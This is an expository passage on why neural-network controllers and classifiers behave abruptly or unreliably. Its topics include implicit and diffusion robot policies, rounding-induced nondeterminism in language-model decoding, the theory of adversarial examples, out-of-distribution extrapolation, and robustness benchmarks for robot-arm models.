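The chosen action can jump even when the energy is continuous. Suppose steering left has an energy of 0.50, steering right has 0.51, and everything in between is above 5. The robot takes the action with the lowest energy, so it steers left. If the tree moves slightly, the energy of steering left may rise to 0.51 and that of steering right may fall to 0.50. Each has changed by only 0.01, but the choice switches from left to right without passing through the angles in between.

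The researchers compared implicit policies with networks trained on squared error. In one simulated task, a particle had to move to one target and then switch abruptly to another. With 2,000 demonstrations, the implicit policies reached 95 percent success in up to 16 dimensions, while the squared-error policies reached it in only up to eight. In another simulated task, a robot arm had to push a block to two targets in turn. The implicit policy succeeded in 99.0 percent of trials and the squared-error policy in 89.7 percent.

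Other results were less clear. A network that predicted a mixture of several bell curves scored 99.7 percent on the two-target task but only 10 percent on a single-target version with camera images, where the implicit policy scored 100 percent. A policy trained with squared error did better than the basic implicit method on two of three standard simulated kitchen tasks. Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, used the implicit approach to steer a car. Safety drivers intervened about as often as with the other methods, and the steering was jerkier. Balesni and colleagues argue that following a road offers too few real choices for the method to help.

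Robotics researchers then turned to generative policies, which sample from a range of possible actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network to refine random numbers, step by step, into a sequence of actions. Different random numbers can lead to different actions in the same situation. In Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the policy sometimes went around the block to the left and sometimes to the right. It kept to one side within each attempt because it carried out several planned actions before planning again. A policy that chose each action separately could chatter, choosing left at one moment and right at the next. Across 15 tasks, Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9 percent over earlier methods.

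Using random numbers does not avoid Buridan's principle. With a fixed number of refinement steps, the final action is normally a continuous function of the random numbers and the observation. If some random numbers lead to going left and others to going right, some must lead to an action in between, such as stopping or hitting the obstacle. Training can make these intermediate actions rare but cannot eliminate them.

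Later experiments cast doubt on whether generative policies succeeded because they chose between alternatives. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared generative and squared-error policies with the same network designs on 28 benchmarks. The generative policies were more than 5 percent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones requiring high precision. The researchers also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had split between left and right, averaging should have ruined performance, but success on Push-T fell only from 97 to 95 percent. Even with the block placed symmetrically, all the sampled paths went to the same side.

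Pan and colleagues suggest that the training data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly identical observations, because camera images and robot positions have so many dimensions. Small differences between the observations are then enough for a network to learn a steep region where its output switches quickly from one action to the other. Policies trained with squared error can do this too. Pan and colleagues still expect these policies to output an action between the two when the data do contain two actions for the same situation. The tree example is therefore still valid, but it may describe fewer real tasks than robotics researchers had assumed.

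Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* by starting the Push-T block 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and pairing every demonstration with its mirror image during training. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seeds. On average, each policy turned the block in its preferred direction in 97.6 percent of attempts, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed, so the task did not favour either.

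The researchers trace the collapse to averaging inside the refinement process. Training adds random noise to each demonstrated action and teaches the network to remove it. After enough noise, left and right actions look alike, and the best squared-error prediction is close to their average. The network should separate them again as the noise decreases, but it learns to do so only weakly, and a small accidental bias then pulls nearly every sample to one side. An exact calculation from the same demonstrations produced both directions in roughly equal numbers, so the fault lies in what the network learned rather than in the diffusion method itself. Zhang and colleagues changed the training to pair each action with similar noise rather than at random, which made the less common choice 6.0 to 14.6 times more frequent on three tasks with two options.

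A policy that always passes the tree on the left is much safer than one that aims at the trunk. But it fails when something blocks the left side, even though its training data included a safe way past on the right. Many parts of a task may offer no such choice, so *MARS Policy* (2026) combines a generative policy with a squared-error policy and allows for several alternatives only where the task has them.

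### Near-ties in language models

Language models make a discrete choice each time they write a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In greedy decoding, the program then always picks the token with the highest score. The decision boundary is where the two highest scores are equal, and the gap between them shows how close the model is to choosing a different token.

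Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose we add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after we add 0.0027.

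A model adds huge numbers of such terms on graphics processors (GPUs). The order can depend on the type and number of GPUs, and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model was tested with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes.

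In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the next word changed from "know" to "have". The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, so one different word can change the rest of the answer.

The consequences were largest for reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. With BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Accuracy varied this much partly because the test has only 30 problems. On a larger mathematics benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.04 points. With FP32, a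 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors, the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, but 49 to 100 percent of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and benchmark.

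They examined 100 school mathematics problems in detail with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The two formats produced different text for 59 of them. In 30 of these, the top two scores were exactly equal in BF16 where the texts first differed. At comparable points in answers that stayed the same, the median gap between the top two scores was about 5.9. Rounding errors in the earlier layers were similar in both groups, so the size of the gap mostly determined whether the text changed.

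Answers with different text can still produce the same result. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, only 26.2 percent of the answers to a programming benchmark were identical in both formats, but 97.6 percent had the same pass-or-fail result when the code was tested. On the mathematics problems, 19 percent of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Such changes can cancel out in an overall accuracy score but still matter to someone who asked one of the questions.

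Du and colleagues tried rounding the scores to the nearest 0.001 and settling ties by a fixed rule, but this had no effect on agreement. The typical difference between formats was about 0.026 per score, much larger than the rounding interval. Wider intervals would have merged more near-ties, but rounding only moves the boundaries, so two nearly equal scores could still have been rounded to different values. Repeating the final calculation in FP32 whenever the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1 percent of steps, worked better. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points with less than 4 percent extra delay. The benefit disappeared when the system handled eight or more requests at once.

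Rewording a prompt can flip the same choices, and more accurate arithmetic can't prevent this, because two phrasings that mean the same to a reader are different inputs to the model and can produce different scores even without rounding. If rewording changes the scores by more than a rounding error would, it can also flip choices where the gap between the scores is wider.

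## How a trained network becomes steep between its examples

A steering network must be steep somewhere if the safe action jumps from left to right, as it does in front of the tree. Image classifiers are often steep even where the task does not require it, such as between two nearly identical photographs of the same van. This happens even though every part of the network is continuous and most parts are not steep on their own.

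### A patchwork of linear pieces

Image networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two such units are enough to make a steep braking controller:

b(s) = 50·ReLU(s − 0.49) − 50·ReLU(s − 0.51)

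Below a score of 0.49, both units are off and the command is 0. Between 0.49 and 0.51, only the first unit is on, and the command rises with a slope of 50. Above 0.51, the second unit cancels any further rise, so the command stays at 1. The function is continuous and consists of three straight pieces.

A large network works the same way in many more dimensions. While the same units stay on, its output is a linear function of the image. When the image changes enough to switch a unit on or off, the network moves to a neighbouring linear piece with a different slope, and the two pieces meet without a gap. A network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Even if only a tiny fraction of them occur, nobody can inspect every piece.

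We can still bound the slope of all the pieces at once. The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. A ReLU never increases a distance, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layer norms. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) gives a general version of this bound for other functions.

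If each of ten layers has a norm of 2, the network's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although no single layer more than doubles a distance. With a norm of 1.1, the limit is only 2.6. The true constant can be far below the bound. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. The bound is 4, but together the layers leave every distance unchanged. Language models may have no such bound, because their main component, self-attention, is not Lipschitz-continuous in general, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness*.

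### Why training increases the slope

Developers usually train a classifier to reduce an error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. Suppose we train the logistic braking curve this way, and an example with a score of 0.51 has the label "obstacle". With k = 4, the curve gives that label a probability of 51 percent, so the error is 0.67. With k = 400, the probability is 98 percent and the error is only 0.02. Even for an easy example with a score of 0.9, the error falls from 0.18 to almost zero. As long as every example is on the correct side of the boundary, a larger k reduces the error.

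This measure depends only on the network's answers at the examples, so it does not penalise a steep rise between them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that standard training does not require the network to resist small alterations to its input. Sometimes the data even force the network to be steep. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) explains that a network must have a large Lipschitz constant if it correctly labels two very close examples from different classes.

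*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) estimated the steepness of trained networks by searching near each test image for the small alteration that changed the network's scores most relative to its size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average steepness was 426 after standard training and 26 after adversarial training, in which developers also train the network on altered images with their correct labels. On a subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the averages were about 32,200 and 288 respectively.

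A network with steeper scores does not necessarily have a decision boundary closer to its examples. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten increases its Lipschitz constant tenfold but leaves every image's label unchanged, which is why von Berg and colleagues consider the constant uninformative by itself. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, the steeper network was also much easier to fool. Small changes to the images reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8 percent to zero, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 83.5 to 43.5 percent.

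### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of small changes to many pixels. Suppose a linear classifier computes a raw score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and summing the results. To raise the score as much as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε, we add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. If there are n pixel values and the average absolute weight is m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

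A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let each change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and let the average absolute weight be 0.01. The score then moves by

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If the raw score was −3, it becomes 2.9, and the logistic function raises the probability of an obstacle from 5 percent to 95 percent.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down at random, the score typically moves by only 0.015, about 390 times less than under a deliberate change. A network can therefore tolerate camera noise and still fail on a deliberate alteration, so testing with random noise can easily miss the problem.

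A deep network behaves almost linearly over small distances, even though it is nonlinear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore calculated how the training error changed with each pixel and moved every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increased the error. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images. Adding random noise of the same size during training hardly helped, and the error rates for two kinds of noise were 86.2 and 90.4 percent. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the error to 17.9 percent in a larger network.

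The calculation explains why such attacks need only small alterations and why very simple models suffer from them too. But it assumes that the original score is small. If the pixels of an ordinary image had an average size of 0.25 and lined up with the weights as well as the alteration does, the score would be about 376 and a change of 5.9 would not matter.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made this objection in general form, arguing that more pixels increase the score as well as the effect of the alteration. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, and the alterations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter or stronger than before. They also built a task without adversarial examples, in which the left half of each image was random noise and the right half was black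 in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, and reaching its boundary meant turning the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

They concluded that high dimension and linearity are not enough, and that the boundary also has to tilt close to the data. Suppose one feature of an image is 1 for obstacles and −1 for clear roads, and a second feature stays within ±0.001. A classifier that adds 100 times the second feature to the first still labels every ordinary image correctly, because the second contributes at most 0.1. But lowering the second feature by 0.02 reduces the score by 2, so the classifier labels an obstacle as a clear road. Without the tilt, changing the label would take a change of more than 1 in the first feature. Testing on ordinary images doesn't reveal the tilt, because the second feature hardly varies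 among them.

### Are all images close to a boundary?

In another explanation, the cause is geometry rather than the classifier. Suppose points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with the northern hemisphere as one class and the southern as the other. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 1/√n of the points are more than n^(−1/4) above or below the equator. For n = 150,528, that means at most 0.26 percent of the points are more than 0.051 above or below it. Nearly every point is therefore close to the boundary, even for a perfect classifier.

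In this example, however, a point that crosses the equator changes its true class, so the perfect classifier makes no mistake. An adversarial example requires the correct class to stay the same. For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) expresses this as a margin condition, under which the input must be farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. Geometry can explain why a slightly misplaced boundary affects so many inputs, but not why the boundary is misplaced.

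Images are also not spread evenly over a sphere. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from every training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual size of alteration | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
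| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The house-number figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and the ImageNet subset has a few similar exceptions. In all four collections, the classes are more than twice as far apart as the size of the usual alteration, so altering two images with different labels by that amount cannot make them identical. This is evidence against the geometric account for these collections, but weaker evidence about photographs in general, because a larger collection might contain closer pairs.

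### Features that people do not use

A network may also rely on patterns that predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists this among the main explanations for adversarial examples and calls such features predictive but non-robust.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels whose values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0.03 in pictures of obstacles and −0.03 in pictures of clear roads. A single pixel barely helps to tell the two classes apart, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The class means are therefore three standard deviations either side of zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9 percent of the time. If someone lowers every pixel in the obstacle pictures by 0.06, the classifier mistakes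 99.9 percent of them for clear roads.

This account offers a reason for the many small weights in the linear calculation. It may also explain why the same altered image often fools networks with different designs, since they can learn the same patterns from similar data, and why adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, since it makes the network discard useful information.

Other researchers had used a similar example to argue that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in that example overlap, unlike those in the image collections they measured, and that the argument requires changing an input by at least the distance between the class averages. The example shows that such features can exist, but not how much real networks depend on them.

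### The law of robustness

A network might also be too small to fit its examples smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound for a network with p parameters that fits n examples, each with d input values. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

Here σ² measures the noise in the labels, the variation that cannot be predicted from the inputs, and ε is how far the network's average squared error on the examples falls below σ². The law therefore applies only if the network fits some of the noise. A network can fit n examples with roughly n parameters, but a smooth fit needs about nd parameters.

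The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of the data that makes any gentle function nearly constant over most inputs. Such a function is therefore unlikely to match varied labels, and the probability that one fixed function matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so a fit becomes plausible only when p reaches about nd/L².

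The MNIST digits have 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring the noise terms, the law requires an L of about 28 for a network with 60,000 parameters and about 1 for one with 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suspected that the effective dimension of such images is much smaller than the number of pixels, perhaps between 15 and 150, which would reduce the number of parameters needed to between 1 and 10 million. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, accuracy on altered digits rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that 10 to 100 billion parameters were needed, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative.

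Von Berg and colleagues extended the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary (the average margin), which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. A classifier with about as many parameters as examples must have a small average margin. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger margins.

Under these assumptions, a network needs many parameters to be robust, but having them may not be enough. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves versions of the law under weaker assumptions about the data, including versions that allow examples to depend on one another. He also cites a type of model that stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

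Lack of data can be as limiting as lack of parameters. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversarially trained network resisted the attack on about 93 percent of its training images but only 43.5 percent of new ones. It had enough parameters to handle altered training images, so its main problem was generalizing this resistance to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of examples, there are tasks on which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning method given that many examples averages even 51 percent accuracy under attack.

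### Stable networks that training misses

When classes are well separated, we can write down a smooth and accurate classifier directly. Suppose every obstacle image is at least 2r from every clear-road image. Yang and colleagues use the function

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest clear road − distance from x to the nearest obstacle) / 2r

At any obstacle image, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Altering an image changes each distance by no more than the size of the alteration, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1/r. An alteration smaller than r therefore can't bring f to zero, and the label stays correct. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual alteration.

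However, the formula requires every possible image of both classes, and training provides only a sample. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than from the images. That seems right for the collections they measured, but even if a good classifier exists, a training method may not be able to find it.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that, for some families of classification tasks, standard training cannot find a network that is both accurate and stable. The proof concerns ReLU networks whose layer sizes developers fix in advance. Given enough examples for those sizes, some network of that size labels every example correctly, but every network of that size gives wrong answers extremely close to some of the examples. The same change to at most two input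 values can cause errors on many examples at once. A network with other layer sizes is both accurate and stable on the same examples.

Adversarial training cannot solve this, because the result holds for every network of the chosen size, whatever the training method. More data can make the problem worse unless the network also grows. Under the law of robustness, a fixed number of parameters likewise becomes inadequate as the number of examples increases.

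The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. In the constructed tasks, the guaranteed distance between examples shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, whereas the distance between photographs in the table is several times the size of the usual alteration. The theorem therefore shows that training does not always find a stable network when one exists, but it does not prove that a fixed network must fail on photographs.

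### Robust accuracy in 2026

The usual measure of progress is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a set limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 networks on RobustBench with the best networks trained without regard to attacks. The most robust entries were as follows.

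| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All three networks date from 2024, as does the newest entry on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' best result on CIFAR-10 in 2020 was 52.3 percent under the same limit and a weaker attack, so adversarial training has improved a great deal since then. But the best entry still fails on a quarter of these small photographs, and a stronger attack might lower the figures further.

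Making a network robust also still lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Part of the difference in the table comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### One extra point in a lidar scan

Robust accuracy measures how well a network withstands a deliberate attacker, but small accidental changes can also make networks fail. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which uses a laser scanner called lidar to record the surroundings as a cloud of points. They used metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as they should be, so testers don't need to know the right answer for either input.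 For example, adding a few points outside the area where the car drives should not make the software miss an obstacle on the road.

They took real scans from Apollo's official website, which normally contain more than 100,000 points each, and added 10 random points outside the driving area. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software then missed an obstacle on the road. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, they reported that one extra point was enough to cause the failure in 24 of those cases, and two points were enough in the other three. Such a point could come from a particle in the air or from sensor noise. The Apollo team told them that "it might happen" because the system was trained by deep learning.

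The scans came from Apollo's training data, so the failures were not due to unfamiliar scenes. The failures seem to conflict with the finding that random changes rarely fool a network, since nobody calculated where to put the points. However, a stray point can be a large change in one place, while the image noise in the linear calculation is a tiny change everywhere. The tests alone do not show whether the cause was a steep region in the network or a jump elsewhere in the detection software, such as a threshold for reporting an obstacle. They also do not measure the risk of a crash, since a car scans the road repeatedly and may detect the obstacle in the next scan.

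## What a network does outside its training data

The altered lidar scans closely resembled scans that Apollo had trained on. But a network also produces an answer for inputs unlike any of its training examples, such as the lorry lying across a snowy road. Training only reduces the error on the examples, so elsewhere the answer depends on the network's design and on how the developers trained it.

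Suppose a car travelling at v metres per second takes v²/15 metres to stop, and we train three models to predict this distance from examples at speeds between 10 and 30 metres per second. All three fit the examples closely. We then use them to predict the stopping distance at 60 metres per second, where the correct answer is 240 metres.

| Model | How it continues beyond the examples | Prediction at 60 m/s |
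|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula with fitted coefficients | Along the same parabola | 240 m |
| ReLU network | In a straight line, with its last slope of about 4 | 180 m |
| Radial basis function network, a sum of narrow bumps centred on the examples | Back down to zero | 0 m |

The quadratic model is right only because we happened to choose the right kind of formula. The ReLU network continues in a straight line because it has a finite number of linear pieces, and the last one extends forever.

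### Confidence that grows with distance

In a classifier, these straight lines lead to overconfidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that if we multiply almost any input by a large enough number, a ReLU network classifies the result with nearly 100 percent confidence.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Eventually the input enters a linear piece that it never leaves. There, the raw score of each class is a straight-line function of α, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows linearly with α. The softmax function, which extends the logistic curve to several classes, turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73 percent, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

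The exception is a piece in which two classes have exactly the same weights, which Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the training data. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, every bump fades far from the examples, so all classes score close to zero and get nearly equal probabilities.

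The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. A distance sensor's reading grows 1,000-fold if it reports millimetres instead of metres. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs. Hein and colleagues found confident answers on images close to random noise, even after they had trained a network to be unsure about the noise. They therefore trained it to be unsure about the most confidently classified image they could find near each noise image, which also made it less confident on unrelated kinds of photograph. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an output class, which prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the ordinary classes far from the training data.

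### Drift towards one answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in networks for images and text. As inputs become less like the training data, the network's output tends towards the single output that would give the lowest training error if the network ignored its input. With squared error, this is the average label. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets and three measures of error.

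Kang and colleagues argue that a network's later layers respond mainly to a few combinations of features, which familiar inputs contain and unfamiliar ones mostly lack. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the constants the layers add. When they calculated the output with no signal at all, it was close to the best single answer to give for every input.

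The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of leaving the training data. Suppose an unfamiliar photograph produces 1 percent of the usual signal in the last layer, so the constants dominate. Multiplying its pixel values by 10,000 would raise the signal to 100 times its usual strength and make the network confident again, but the fixed range of pixel values prevents this. The drift is only a tendency, and adversarial examples are an exception, presumably because an attacker chooses the alteration to produce a strong signal.

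Drifting towards a constant is safe only if the constant is a safe answer. If 2 percent of the training images show an obstacle, the braking network drifts towards a score of 0.02. The lorry in the snow received this score, so the car did not brake.

Kang and colleagues tested whether developers can choose a better constant output for a network to fall back on when its inputs are unfamiliar. They set a reward of 1 for naming the right class of an image, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right label in its training data.

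### Equal scores, different models

Models that perform equally well on test data resembling their training data can still disagree on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm, provide an example. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models on LIBERO and on versions of its tasks with altered conditions, such as camera position, lighting or object layout. The models' average success ranged only from 96.5 to 98.1 percent on the standard tasks, but from 70.7 to 85.3 percent on the altered ones. The model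 with the lowest standard score, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, did best on the altered tasks, while the model with the highest standard score came fifth.

The comparison of these six models shows that the standard test is a poor guide to robustness, but it does not isolate underspecification, because the models differed in data and design. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two more closely matched controllers, both built on the same pretrained video model. They did about equally well on LIBERO but scored 78.3 and 51.5 percent on altered tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues measured about 71 percent for the weaker controller in a test that left out reworded instructions. The clearest example is still the ten diffusion policies that preferred different directions for turning a block, since they differed only in their random seeds.

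### Cues that hold only in training

A network can also fit its examples through shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but not elsewhere. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still went to its usual place and grasped at the air. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the motion. In the training data, the bottle was always in almost the same place, so going to that place fitted the examples as well as going to the bottle.

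In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) swapped two objects and then shifted both. In all nine such trials, π0.5 ignored the object named in the instruction and followed the one that had taken its usual place to its new position. This suggests that the robot was not just replaying a fixed motion. Across 381 trials with various changes, most failures looked like competent work on a different task. π0.5 followed behaviour from the training data in 69 percent of attempts and broke down into incoherent movement in only 4 percent.

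### Moving the camera, the robot and the objects

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them.

| Model | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
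| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which seems fair for turning the camera by 2 degrees but less so for doubling its distance from the scene, as some tests did. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. When the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored only 16.8 percent. But in *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, success often required the wrist camera itself to stay close to its usual position.

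Wang and colleagues later tested six models and found the same order of difficulty. The models' average success rate was 58 percent with camera changes, 60 percent with changes to the robot and 95 percent with lighting changes. The correct movement stays the same when the lighting changes, but moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room.

Models that scored over 90 percent on LIBERO did worst when the correct action changed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. Fei and colleagues changed which object the robot had to pick up, and success fell almost to zero. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks barely changed, so it had apparently learned to choose the object from the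 scene alone.

Performance outside the training data sometimes declines gradually rather than abruptly. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a household robot policy at three levels of severity. For one kind of change, success fell from 73.8 percent to 55.0, 22.5 and zero as severity increased. When the robot's base started in a different position, success fell by only 7.5, 15.0 and 26.3 percentage points. A sudden drop in success can also come from a gradual change in the robot's movements, since a gripper that misses a bottle by two centimetres fails completely.

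### More data and more varied data

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated runs with varied scenes. Its overall success rate on the altered tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. The rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent on tasks with camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent on tasks with changes to the arm's starting pose. The same automated process produced both the new training runs and the tests, so the training distribution probably now included many camera views that had been unfamiliar.

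Other camera experiments have a similar limitation. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026), policies trained with cameras at angles between −20 and 20 degrees did much better than policies trained at a single angle, but all the test angles were within that range. *InfiNoVA* (2026) reports that random camera positions reduced a single-view policy's success rate from 65.3 to 7.5 percent, and that training on artificially generated views raised it to 40.5 percent.

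Collecting more of the same data helps less than collecting varied data. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original LIBERO demonstrations used for training from 25 to 100 percent, success with swapped objects or changed tasks remained at least 34 percentage points below success on the standard tasks. They then trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations, recorded in either one layout or four. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts after training in one layout and 30 of 40 after training in four. This rose to 35 when each training step paired demonstrations of the same instruction in different layouts. None of the tested positions had appeared in training, so memorising extra positions does not fully explain the improvement.

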